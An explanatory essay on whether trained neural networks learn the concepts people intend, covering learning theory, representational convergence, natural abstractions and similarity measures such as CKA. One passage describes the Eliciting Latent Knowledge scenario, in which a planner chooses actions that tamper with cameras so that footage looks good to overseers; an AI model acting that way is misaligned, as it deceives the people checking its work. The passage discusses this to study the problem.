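# Do Trained Neural Networks Learn Human Concepts? The Evidence from Model Comparisons, Brains and Probes

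## What it means for a network to be able to represent a human concept

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose its architecture (the number of layers and the connections between them) and supply examples, but they do not write its rules by hand. An algorithm called an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The trained network can sort cases, for example by whether a picture shows a tree. People also sort cases, using concepts that they mostly could not put into words. Whether the two ways of sorting match is an old question in psychology and philosophy. It also matters in practice because some proposals for making machine learning safe work only if the network can learn the concept people have in mind.

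### Concepts, rules and sets of rules

A concept here is a way of sorting cases into those that fall under it and those that do not, such as "tree" or "true statement". Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, adds that having a concept also means being able to do things with it, as a child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, which is a low bar. The intended concept is the particular one that the people training a system want it to learn, including how it classifies cases absent from the training data. A network could therefore learn many human concepts without learning the intended one.

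For each input, every layer of a network computes a list of numbers, called its activations. That list is the layer's representation of the input, and it is usually the only information about the input that later layers receive.

Learning theory describes a learner by its hypothesis set, which is all the rules from inputs to labels that it could in principle output. Each rule is called a hypothesis. A concept is realizable if the set contains it, exactly or within a stated error. If the set does not contain it, even the best rule in the set makes some mistakes, and its error rate is called the approximation error. More labeled examples cannot reduce this error.

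Membership matters because the classic guarantees assume it. Ben David (2024), in lecture slides on learning theory, gives the simplest one. If a finite set of |H| rules contains the true labelling rule, then with probability above 1 − δ, any rule in the set that fits more than ln(|H|/δ)/ε randomly drawn examples has an error rate below ε. For a million rules, with ε and δ both at 1%, about 1,850 examples are enough. This guarantee does not hold without the assumption that the true rule is in the set.

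### Almost any rule, and the rules that training reaches

A large network's hypothesis set, taken at face value, contains nearly everything. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels in two standard photograph collections with random ones and trained ordinary image networks on them. On CIFAR10, which has ten categories, a network with about 1.6 million adjustable numbers fitted 100% of the random labels but scored 9.78% on new pictures, which is about chance. The same network trained on the true labels also fitted its training pictures perfectly, and it got 85.75% of new pictures right. On ImageNet, with a million random labels across 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20%.

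A large network's nominal hypothesis set contains practically any intended concept, but this is almost no evidence that the network will learn it, because the set also contains the concept's opposite and every mixture of the two. For any collection of labelled examples and any new case, some rule in the set fits all the examples and returns "yes" for the new case, and another fits them equally well and returns "no". Whether the network learns the concept depends on its effective hypothesis set, the rules that a learner would reach in practice with its architecture, prior training, optimiser and a feasible amount of data.

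*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules a network can represent with the rules it learns. The networks took seven yes-or-no inputs, which makes 128 possible cases and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible rules, and the architecture could express all of them. They trained on 64 of the cases. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules (2⁶⁴) fit those 64 labels perfectly, and a rule drawn at random from that group does no better than chance on the other 64 cases. Trained networks did far better than chance when the target rule was simple. Over 1,000 random starting points, the rule they reached most often was typically simpler than the target. Drawing the starting weights from a wider spread weakened this preference for simplicity, although the architecture could still express the same rules. The networks then tended to reach rules more complex than the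 target and made more mistakes on simple targets.

The effective set has a blurred edge, then. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes the situation as a flexible set of rules combined with a "soft inductive bias", a preference for some rules that never quite excludes the others. A long-standing bound that Wilson uses puts a price on the preference. Give every rule h a weight P(h) in advance, with the weights adding up to one. Then, for error rates between 0 and 1 and n labelled examples, with probability at least 1 − δ:

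true error of h ≤ training error of h + √( (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n )

Suppose we want the two errors to differ by at most 0.1, with 95% confidence. By the bound, about 500 examples are enough for a rule with weight 2⁻¹⁰, and about 35,000 are enough for a rule with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A learner may need fewer, but these numbers illustrate that a concept at the far edge of the set takes more labels to learn than people are willing to supply. The bound also concerns average error on cases drawn in the same way as the examples, so it gives no guarantee for a kind of case that the examples never include.

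The hypothesis set is explicit when we freeze a trained network and train only a linear head on top of it. The frozen network turns each input into its representation, a list of d numbers, and the head classifies the input by comparing a weighted sum of those numbers with a threshold. The hypothesis set is therefore every choice of d weights and one threshold. A computer can solve a small linear programming problem to determine exactly whether the set contains two rules that fit all the labels so far but differ on a new case. However, what the head can learn depends entirely on what the d numbers contain.

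### Two doctors

Suppose two doctors examine each of a series of scans. The feature x₁ is 1 if the first doctor reports a tumour and 0 if not, and x₂ is defined the same way for the second doctor. The intended concept is "the doctors agree", which holds when both report a tumour or neither does. People label (0,0) "yes" and both (0,1) and (1,0) "no". The series happens to include no scan on which both doctors report a tumour, so no one labels (1,1).

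A linear rule returns "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and b sets the threshold. To fit the labels, the rule must satisfy three conditions:

- (0,0) is "yes", so b > 0
- (0,1) is "no", so w₂ + b ≤ 0
- (1,0) is "no", so w₁ + b ≤ 0

At (1,1) the score is w₁ + w₂ + b, which equals (w₁ + b) + (w₂ + b) − b. Neither bracket is above zero, and b is positive, so the score is below zero. Every linear rule that fits the labels therefore returns "no" at (1,1), where the intended answer is "yes". These rules all compute "neither doctor reports a tumour" instead of the intended concept.

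More labels of the same three kinds would not change this. If a labelled (1,1) scan is added, no linear rule fits all four kinds of case. The best linear rule gets three of the four right, so the approximation error is 25% if the four are equally common.

Now add a third feature, the product x₁x₂, which is 1 only when both doctors report a tumour. It is 0 in every labelled case, so the labels place no constraint whatever on its weight, w₃. Here are two rules that both use b = 1 and w₁ = w₂ = −2:

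| Case | Intended answer | Score with w₃ = 0 | Score with w₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), labelled | yes | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1), labelled | no | −1 | −1 |
| (1,0), labelled | no | −1 | −1 |
| (1,1), unlabelled | yes | −3 | 1 |

Both rules fit the three labels but give different answers for the fourth case. A learner that compares the rules can detect that the labels don't determine this case and ask a person, and a single answer is enough to decide between the two rules.

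### Learners that ask

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) use the term "inductive ambiguity identification" for the problem of getting a system to detect cases that its training data do not settle, and to query the user only about those. They illustrate it with a parable about a network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks in its pictures stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to distinguish the pictures by brightness. A better learner would have flagged that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and asked the user about such cases.

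They look most closely at KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning. The learner keeps every hypothesis that has done well so far. When the remaining hypotheses give nearly the same answer for a new case, the learner outputs that answer. When they differ by more than a set tolerance, it outputs a "don't know" symbol and a person supplies the label. Under the right conditions, the learner needs only a limited number of these labels and makes no serious mistakes, which is a much stronger guarantee than a low average error.

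The main condition is that the set contains a correct hypothesis, which Taylor and colleagues call "a strong realizability assumption". In the doctors example, which doesn't meet this condition, the surviving rules for two features are unanimous at (1,1). The method treats unanimity as permission to proceed, so the learner never asks, and there is no warning of the failure. According to an online essay, *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, the method works "very badly" if the set lacks the wanted hypothesis, but if the set contains it, the learner either finds it or reports that it is uncertain. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk on the same agenda, acknowledges that the assumption is unrealistic, since the universe will not be among hypotheses that "need to fit in your head".

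Making the set of candidate rules enormous does not help. Among all the rules a large network can nominally represent, some pair of surviving rules disagrees on every new case, so the learner never stops asking for labels. A linear head has a milder version of this problem. On a representation of 1,000 numbers, the learner typically can't settle new cases until it has something like 1,000 labels. Known efficient KWIK algorithms cover only simple sets, such as a short list of rules or linear rules in few dimensions. Taylor and colleagues also mention a version that tolerates a concept missing from the set, but the number of questions it asks can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

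The MIRI talk suggests a weaker requirement, a "grain of truth", in which the learner's prior must give any rule at least 1/k of the weight that an ideal, correct prior would. This is similar to Wilson's picture, in that the intended concept need not be favoured but its share can't be vanishingly small.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

People who say that a network "has" a concept may mean any of these, from weakest to strongest:

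1. The concept's information is present. Some procedure, however elaborate, could recover the concept's verdicts from the representation.
2. The concept is linearly readable. A linear head on the representation can recover them.
3. The network uses the concept. Altering the relevant part of the representation alters the output in the way the concept would dictate.
4. Training on ordinary labels selects the concept. Of all the rules that fit the labels, training arrives at one that also matches the concept on unlabelled cases.

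A representation can easily contain information about a concept without making it easy to read. The pair (x₁, x₂) alone determines whether the doctors agree, but no linear rule can extract the answer from it. The raw pixels of a photograph contain everything an image network could compute about it. Readability is a stricter requirement than presence, and researchers test it with linear probes, which are linear heads trained to check whether a labelled property can be read from a representation.

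A network's activations can carry a concept that the network does not use. Freiesleben says that part of a network represents a concept only if the part is active when the concept applies and removing it takes away the concept's effect on the prediction. For example, a classifier may separate huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, while its activations might well also carry the animal's shape, with no effect on the answer. Ranking use above linear readability is only roughly right, because a network could also use a concept in a form that a linear head cannot read at the layer in question.

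In the doctors example, selection can fail even when readability holds. With the product feature in place, "the doctors agree" is in the set. But standard training often penalises large weights, and w₃ multiplies a feature that is zero in every labelled case, so the penalty pushes w₃ to zero without worsening the fit. Training then produces "neither doctor reports a tumour". *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) raises the same concern on a larger scale. It describes a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may have the information that tampering took place, but training on what looks good never elicits it.

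Ambiguity identification is attractive because a person, rather than the learning algorithm, chooses among the rules that fit the labels. The intended concept only has to be one of those rules. For a linear head, this requires that the concept be linearly readable from the network's representation and that there be enough labels.

### From likeness to membership

Checking every intended concept in every network is impractical, so people look for a general reason to expect that networks can represent the concepts we intend. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that the world leads any capable learner towards certain concepts. The argument for ideas like this usually has three steps, each of which can fail separately. First, networks resemble one another, so they have presumably found structure that exists in the world. Second, people learned from the same world, so networks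 resemble us. Third, if networks resemble us, they can represent the concept we intend.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) argues that bigger networks are more strongly biased towards simple fits, and so should converge on a smaller space of solutions. If that is right, fewer labels would be needed to single out one solution, but a particular concept would also be more likely to fall outside the space, as "the doctors agree" fell outside the linear rules.

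Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, a review across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, report that object-recognition models that perform better often match human judgements worse, so a better model is not necessarily more like people.

The last step is the one that gets the least attention. Compare two representations of the doctors' four cases, (x₁, x₂) and (x₁, x₂, 0.1 × x₁x₂). The distances between cases differ by at most half a percent from one to the other, so a measure of likeness built on those distances would rate the two as practically identical. Yet the intended concept is realizable from the representation with the faint third number and not from the one without it. (Even there, with the other weights as in the table, the third weight would have to exceed 30, which a training procedure that prefers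 small weights will resist.)

Real networks build features of this kind. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?*, a short page that describes its own question as open, quotes work by Olah and colleagues, who found circuits in an image network that compute AND, OR or XOR over high-level visual features. XOR means "one but not both", so "both or neither" is XOR with the answer reversed. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, each with its own "both or neither" feature, so finding the circuit for one pair doesn't show that the network has built the feature for the pair someone has in mind.

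## Theoretical reasons to expect shared representations, and reasons to doubt them

Theory gives only partial reason to expect that networks can represent the concepts people intend. Most theoretical work is about whether two networks learn similar representations, and less is about whether those representations contain the concepts people use.

### Three arguments for convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives three arguments for convergence, based on the data that networks train on, the size of their hypothesis sets and their preference for simple rules.

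Every example and every task rules out some representations, and fewer representations can support a thousand tasks than can support ten. Predicting the next word of any text amounts to a very large number of tasks, so networks trained to do it should have few possible representations. The example of the two doctors shows this on a small scale. Suppose a network represents each of their four cases by three numbers, and a linear head must be able to answer every possible yes-or-no question about the cases. It can do so only if the four points do not all lie in one plane, and any two such arrangements differ by a shift and an invertible linear map, which can rotate, stretch or shear space but never flatten it. Enough tasks therefore determine what a linear head can read, but not the distances between cases, since the head can still answer every question when the third number is as small as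 0.1 × x₁x₂.

This argument applies only if the networks share tasks, or at least have tasks that depend on the same facts. A network whose only task is to report whether either doctor saw a tumour can discard everything else about the scans. The paper restricts its claim to systems that must do well at many tasks, because a specialised system may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

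One argument for shared representations is that larger networks can compute a larger set of functions. It supposes that some representation is the best possible for the training objective. Small networks may be unable to compute it, in which case they will settle on different approximations. Larger networks can compute it, so they should converge on it even if their architectures differ. The most doubtful condition for this is that there is only one best representation. Convergence also requires enough data and an optimiser that finds that representation.

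Networks can agree on all the training data and still work differently inside. For example, a network with a billion weights could detect dogs in a needlessly elaborate way. A bias towards simple solutions should prevent this, but the argument for shared representations also requires "simple" to mean much the same thing for different architectures. Even then, the bias may not favour human concepts. In experiments by Mingard and colleagues, networks most often learned a rule simpler than the target, so two networks could converge on the same unintended rule.

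### Same predictions, same representation?

Whether there is only one best representation is a mathematical question, and for a large family of models it has a partial answer. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study models that assign probabilities to outputs like this:

p(y | x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x) · g(y′) ), summed over all possible outputs y′

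Here f(x) is the last layer's representation of the input, a list of M numbers. Each possible output y has its own list of M numbers, g(y), and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Many classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Suppose two such models give every output the same probability on every input. The proof that their representations match takes four steps:

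1. Divide the probability of one output, a, by that of another, b. The sum at the bottom of the formula cancels.
2. Take the logarithm. What remains is (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x), so the two models must agree on this number for every input.
3. Repeat for M pairs of outputs whose differences point in independent directions. This gives M equations for the M numbers in f(x).
4. Solve them. The result is f′(x) = A f(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input.

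The two representations may look different, but a linear head can compute the same rules from either, because A converts any weights on one into equivalent weights on the other. So if an intended concept is linearly readable from one model, it is also linearly readable from the other. This kind of similarity is much more useful than having similar distances.

The theorem has a condition, which Roeder and colleagues call diversity, that the model must have more possible outputs than its representation has numbers. Language models easily meet it. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 word pieces, and its representations have at most a few thousand numbers. A classifier with ten categories meets it only if its last layer has nine numbers or fewer, and the last layer of an image classifier usually has hundreds. The theorem also covers only the last layer and assumes identical predictions,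 which never quite happens. Roeder and colleagues report that representations get closer to a linear match as data, network size and training increase.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that two models can make almost identical predictions without having similar representations. They construct pairs of models whose KL divergence, the standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, shrinks towards zero while their representations stay fixed and no linear map takes one to the other.

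An example with five labels in two dimensions illustrates the construction. The labels are spaced evenly around a circle, and each input's representation is an arrow of length 1 pointing at its label. In the first network the order around the circle is cat, dog, horse, lorry, ship. In the second it is cat, lorry, dog, ship, horse. As the labels' own vectors, g(y), get longer, the two networks' predictions become nearly identical. At length 10, both networks give the correct label a probability of 99.8%, and the KL divergence between their predictions is about 0.02. At length 20 it is below 0.0001. The predictions differ almost only in how the tiny remaining probability is divided. For a picture of a cat, the first network assigns most of it to dog and ship, and the second assigns most of it to lorry and horse.

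A straight line separates the animals from the vehicles in the first network but not in the second, where the two kinds alternate around the circle. So "animal" is linearly readable only from the first network, even though both networks give the same answers.

This proves that such pairs exist but leaves open whether ordinary training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that some performed about equally well but had substantially dissimilar representations, apparently through a mechanism similar to the one in the example. On synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance, based on the logarithms of probability ratios, and prove that a small value of it limits how dissimilar the representations can be. In the example, the first network gives "dog" a probability of about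 one in a thousand for a cat picture, and the second about one in seventy million. That difference is large on the stricter distance but does not affect accuracy. Next-word prediction probably constrains these small probabilities better than picture labels do, because many words can follow the same text and the data show how often each one does.

### How a concept becomes a direction

Two networks can share a hypothesis set that lacks the concept people want, so it also matters how a human concept becomes linearly readable. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) answers this question exactly for a very small case. Its basic network has two layers that only multiply and add, and the inputs vary in two concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue).

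Subtracting the average representation of red circles from that of red squares gives an arrow that points from "circle" to "square" among red things. The same subtraction for blue things gives a second arrow. The cosine of the angle between the two arrows is a score, α, which equals 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles. Yang and colleagues call this score abstraction, and neuroscientists call it parallelism. It largely determines whether a probe trained to tell squares from circles only on red things works on blue ones. The probe's error rate on blue things is roughly Φ(−αd), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d measures how well separated the blue squares and blue circles are. With d = 2, the error is about 2% when α is 1, 16% when α is 0.5, and 50%, the same as guessing, when α is 0.

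What lowers the score is the interaction of the two concepts, meaning the contrast between red squares and blue circles on one side and red circles and blue squares on the other. Let ν be the strength of the interaction divided by the strength of shape. It has one value for the inputs and another for the targets, the outputs that the network is trained to produce. After long training the score settles at

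α = (1 − √(ν_in × ν_target)) / (1 + √(ν_in × ν_target))

If the targets label shape and colour separately, ν_target is 0 and the score reaches 1 for any inputs. If ν_in is 1 and ν_target is 0.04, the score ends at 0.67. People can design labels without interactions, but they can't do the same for the next word in a text.

How the score reaches that final value depends on the starting weights. In the usual case where shape outweighs the interaction overall, a network that starts with very small weights gets close to perfect parallelism and stays there for a long time before drifting down. A network that starts with large weights never gets much above the final value. Extra layers move the score from that of the raw inputs towards that of the targets, so depth helps when the targets are cleaner than the inputs.

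Real networks also apply a nonlinearity, a simple function applied to each number, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Yang and colleagues prove, for very wide networks and two families of nonlinearity, that this step multiplies the parallelism score by a factor between 0 and 1, so it can never raise a positive score and generally lowers it. With ReLU, even perfectly clean labels no longer guarantee a score of 1, because the score also depends on the inputs.

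They tested this in two current models by removing the nonlinearity just before the measured layer. In DINOv3, an image model, parallelism for shape improved or held steady in every layer. In Gemma 4, a language model, it improved for all 18 concepts they tried, such as the difference between an English word and its Spanish translation. Linear probes generalized to new cases at least as well as before for 17 of the 18 concepts, but the average gain was only about one percentage point. The weakening seems real but small for concepts like these.

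The interaction between shape and colour, which the theory treats as "noise", might itself be a concept that people want. It has the same form as the doctors' "both or neither", with shape and colour in place of the two reports. A perfect parallelism score means that the interaction is absent from the average representations, so no linear head can read it from them. Training that turns two concepts into clean directions therefore removes this third one. Nonlinearities have the opposite effect when they weaken the parallelism of shape, because the interaction then becomes stronger relative to it.

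### One world behind the data

Images and text look nothing alike, so networks trained on them need some further reason to agree. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* offers one, with a proof for an idealised world. The world is a sequence of separate events, and each kind of data, or modality, shows every event in its own way. A learner sees pairs of observations and has to judge whether they occurred close together in time or came from random moments. Under mild conditions, the best representation for this task makes the dot product of any two observations equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

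PMI(a, b) = ln( P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

Suppose spaniels and sofas each account for 10% of observations, and 4% of neighbouring pairs consist of a spaniel and a sofa. Chance would give 1%, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 4, or 1.39. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption, these percentages are the same in pictures and in text. Models trained on each therefore learn the same table of dot products, and linear heads on the two representations can compute the same rules.

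The proof depends on that one-to-one match between events and observations. Suppose wolfhounds are as common as spaniels but make up only 0.5% of neighbouring pairs with sofas, which gives a PMI of −0.69. If the captions use "dog" for both breeds, the text learner gets a single value of 0.81 where the image learner has 1.39 and −0.69. The text doesn't distinguish the breeds, so no amount of training on it can recover the difference. The paper acknowledges that the proof fails when observations lose information or vary at random. It also gives "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of a thought that is easy to write but very hard to photograph. It suggests instead that two representations can match only up to a cap set by the information their data share. That cap may prevent a network trained on images from learning many of the concepts people most want to teach a machine, such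 as honesty or consent.

### Natural abstractions

The PMI argument predicts a shared geometry without predicting which concepts it contains. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed, goes further. An abstraction in his sense is a short summary of a system that keeps the information needed to predict things elsewhere and drops the rest. A litre of gas has an astronomical number of moving molecules, but its temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict what it will do to an engine. The hypothesis has three parts:

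1. The world abstracts well. For most systems, a short summary holds nearly everything that matters far away.
2. People use these summaries. They are the objects and categories of everyday thought and language.
3. Many kinds of learner, including brains and neural networks, converge on roughly the same summaries.

Each part could be true without the others. For example, physics might permit good summaries while human vocabulary follows convenience or custom. The most hopeful version, known as "alignment by default", is that a network trained only to predict would form the concepts that human values refer to. Proponents also expect the natural summaries to be discrete, so that a learner either has the concept "tree" or lacks it, with no smooth range of similar concepts in between. That would make concepts much easier to teach, because a few labelled examples would rule out all the alternatives.

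Wentworth and David Lorell make the idea precise with what they call a natural latent. In a system divided into parts, this is a hidden quantity that meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that once a learner knows the quantity, one part gives no further information about the others. The second, redundancy, is that any single part is enough to work the quantity out. Both usually hold only approximately. For example, suppose someone tosses a bent coin 2,000 times and splits the results into two piles of 1,000. Anyone who knows the coin's bias learns nothing about one pile from the other, and either pile alone is enough to estimate the bias to within a couple of percentage points.

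Suppose two learners make the same predictions about the parts but use different hidden quantities, and one learner's quantity satisfies mediation while the other's satisfies redundancy. Then the first quantity determines the second. Once the value of the first is fixed, the parts are independent of each other. The second can be worked out from either part alone, and a quantity that can be worked out from each of two independent parts must be constant. If both quantities satisfy both conditions, each determines the other, and the learners share a concept even if they encode it differently.

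This result is more helpful than general similarity because it picks out particular concepts, but it only covers concepts that meet the conditions. If the two doctors are both reliable and make mistakes independently, "the patient has a tumour" roughly satisfies both conditions, since it explains why the reports match and we can infer it from either report. "The doctors agree" satisfies neither, because we can't tell from one report whether they agree, and once we know that they do, one report determines the other. The theorem would lead us to expect any good predictor to have something like the concept "tumour", but it implies nothing about whether a predictor has a concept of agreement.

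### Different sensors, different goals

The online essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two systems converge on the same abstractions, they do so almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", and a person who has never encountered a computer will not have the concept "laptop". These examples are easy to dismiss because the learners received different information.

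In the essay's best example, two agents with the same senses and limits have no concept in common because they have different goals. The first agent looks at a board of 6 by 6 squares, each black or white, and can move a cursor and flip squares. It scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. With unlimited memory, its program could list what to do for each of the 36 squares, but a short program will need the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". An identical agent that scores points for white squares on the outer rim and black squares in the middle will need "rim" and "middle" instead. The essay concludes that if the hypothesis holds only for systems with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical abstractions.

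A reply in the comments accepts that learners need roughly the same environment but denies the rest. People cannot see radio waves or infrared, yet both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. According to the reply, narrow agents use only some of the available natural abstractions, while agents with general abilities need nearly all of them. An agent could do without them, for instance by simulating every particle, but it would need enormous amounts of computing or data. The reply also accepts that the hypothesis could be refuted by highly capable systems with different goals and constraints that fail to converge. Agents in a 36-square game are far too limited for that test, so the example doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it does show that a narrow network may lack any particular concept, even a simple one.

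In another comment, both agents share a board. Each now has to predict squares that the other keeps flipping, so the first agent has a reason to learn "rim" and "middle". This may be the best reason to expect human concepts in language models. A network that predicts human writing is in a similar position, and it gains from representing the categories people write with, whether or not those categories are natural in Wentworth's sense. It therefore matters much less whether "justice" reflects the structure of the world or the history of one species.

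### Convergence that depends on circumstances

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, another online essay, proposes that learners under similar pressures in similar environments will often arrive at the same concept, and that this concept can be robust and useful but still depend on some feature the learners happen to share. Evolution offers an analogy. Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins have very different ancestors but strikingly similar bodies, because all three had to move fast through water. The shark's shape depends on having a backbone, however, and squid, which are also fast predators of the open sea but have no backbone, look nothing like them.

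The essay's main case is image classification. A standard classifier and a person both call a photograph of an apple an apple, but a change to the pixels that the person hardly notices can make the classifier confidently label it a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once and required consistent answers across them. People could recognise the changes needed to fool these classifiers. When a cloud was turned into a mountain, for instance, the image gained a dark outline and the white of the cloud became snow. The essay concludes that human-like concepts of mountains and elephants emerge from internet photographs, provided the architecture has something like this constraint on scale.

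One commenter objects that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to save time and memory, are practically universal. If learners must share more than these, the commenter adds, the hypothesis loses the strength that made it interesting. But the image classifiers were under both pressures, and their concept of "apple" still differed from the human one. A defender could answer that the classifiers were too weak or too narrow to count, and the theory does not yet specify how capable a learner has to be. This case shows that agreement on ordinary photographs is poor evidence of agreement on unusual ones, which the intended concept also covers. The essay raises the same concern about moral concepts. A model's idea of "good" could match the human one in many cases and still diverge once a powerful system optimises hard for it.

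Shared data may also explain much of the convergence. Image networks learn from pictures that people thought worth taking, with cameras built to suit human eyes, and language networks learn from what people thought worth writing. When the two represent cars similarly, the similarity may reflect what people notice about cars rather than the structure of the world. Adding satellite images or protein structures widens the sample, but people also designed the instruments that produce these data and chose what to measure. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* acknowledges that researchers often try to build systems that perform like people, which could itself push networks towards human-like representations.

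Agreement among networks trained on data from the same source is not good evidence that they have discovered reality, because it cannot show whether the source is a fair sample of the world. This objection weakens the case that networks acquire human concepts less, because data that people have filtered carry human categories. But that case then depends on the training data, which developers can change. There would be far less reason to expect a network trained mostly on physical simulations, or by trial and error against an automatic score, to sort cases the way people do.

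## How similarity between networks is measured, and the first evidence that it grows

Researchers look for convergence by giving two networks the same inputs and comparing the representations they produce. They can't compare these number by number, because the 17th number in one network needn't correspond to the 17th in the other, and one network may use 768 numbers where the other uses 4,096. Most methods instead compare how the two networks arrange the inputs relative to one another, for example whether both put spaniels close to wolfhounds and far from lorries.

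### Comparing whole arrangements

Neuroscientists use representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare things as different as a brain region and a computer model. Its appeal, as *Representational geometry* explains, is that nobody has to work out which neuron corresponds to which unit of the model. Let xᵢ be one system's representation of input i and yᵢ the other's. Choose a distance d, compute it for every pair of inputs in each system, and correlate the two lists:

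RSA = correlation of d(xᵢ, xⱼ) with d(yᵢ, yⱼ), over all pairs of inputs i < j

Ninety-six pictures give two lists of 4,560 distances, one from each representation. Researchers often compare the lists with a rank correlation, which depends only on which pairs of pictures are closer than which others. If d is straight-line distance, then shifting, rotating, mirroring or uniformly scaling either representation doesn't change the RSA score. Another common choice for d is one minus the correlation between two inputs' lists of numbers. In that case, rescaling each input's list separately doesn't change the score, but shifting or rotating the whole space can.

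Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced as a way of comparing networks, uses dot products instead of distances. First subtract the average representation from every xᵢ, and do the same for every yᵢ. Then fill in two tables, K with Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ and L with Lᵢⱼ = yᵢ · yⱼ. In its simplest form, linear CKA,

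CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

where each sum runs over all the entries of the tables. The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other. It ignores shifts, rotations, mirror images, reordering of the units and uniform scaling, but it does respond to stretching the space in one direction.

Kornblith and colleagues had a practical reason for counting stretches as differences. They proved that an index that ignores every invertible linear map gives the same result for all representations with at least as many units as there are test inputs. Many layers are that wide, so such an index could not tell them apart.

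As a result, CKA responds to different changes than a linear head does. If we multiply the first number in the doctors' representation (x₁, x₂) by 10, a linear head can still compute exactly the same rules, but the CKA between the two versions is only 0.71. If we instead add the faint third number that makes "the doctors agree" realizable, the CKA with the original pair is 0.99999, because the score depends mostly on the directions in which the inputs vary most. So a high CKA doesn't guarantee that linear heads on two networks have the same hypothesis set, and a low one doesn't rule it out.

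### Counting shared neighbours

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score uses only the inputs closest to each other. For each input i, find its k nearest neighbours in each network, S(xᵢ) and S(yᵢ), and count how many appear in both sets:

score = average over all inputs i of |S(xᵢ) ∩ S(yᵢ)| / k

In the example below, network A represents each of five photographs by a single number that mostly reflects what kind of thing the photograph shows. Network B's number reflects size, and k is 2.

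| Photograph | A's number | B's number | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 1 | wolfhound, spaniel | spaniel, wolfhound | 2 |
| spaniel | 1 | 2 | wolfhound, cat | cat, wolfhound | 2 |
| wolfhound | 2 | 7 | spaniel, cat | lorry, spaniel | 1 |
| lorry | 8 | 9 | ship, cat | wolfhound, ship | 1 |
| ship | 9 | 14 | lorry, cat | lorry, wolfhound | 1 |

The networks share 7 neighbours out of 10, so the score is 0.7, but random choices would score 0.5 because each photograph has only four possible neighbours. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, each of one network's ten neighbours has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being among the other's ten, so unrelated networks score about 0.0098. A score of 0.135 is then nearly 14 times the chance level, but it means that the networks share only 1.35 neighbours in ten on average.

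The score ignores rotation, uniform scaling, the order of the neighbours and almost everything about inputs that are far apart. Two networks can therefore get a perfect score and still differ in what a linear head can extract from them. Suppose one network represents water at various temperatures as points along a straight line, and another as points along a gentle arc. Every point has the same neighbours in both. A straight cut can separate the lukewarm points from all the others on the arc, but on the line it can only separate hotter from colder.

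Scores can also be low for networks that behave alike. The two classifiers that arranged five labels around a circle in different orders made almost identical predictions, but if we take one picture per label and set k to 2, they share no neighbours, and their CKA is also exactly 0.

### Joining two networks together

Model stitching is a test of whether one network can use another's representation. Take the early layers of network B and the later layers of network A, freeze both, and put one small trainable layer between them. Train only that layer, on A's original task. The stitching penalty is the extra error of the combined network:

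penalty = (lowest error of B's early layers + connecting layer + A's later layers) − (error of A)

If the connecting layer is linear, the test is unaffected by invertible linear maps of B's representation, or by anything in it that A's later layers don't need. For example, adding 1,000 random numbers to a representation lowers its CKA with the original but doesn't affect stitching, because the connecting layer can discard them (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021, *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*). The penalty is also easier to interpret than a score between 0 and 1, because it is the accuracy lost. A powerful connecting layer could learn the task by itself, so Bansal and colleagues also tried an untrained network in place of B. Its penalty was high, especially in later layers.

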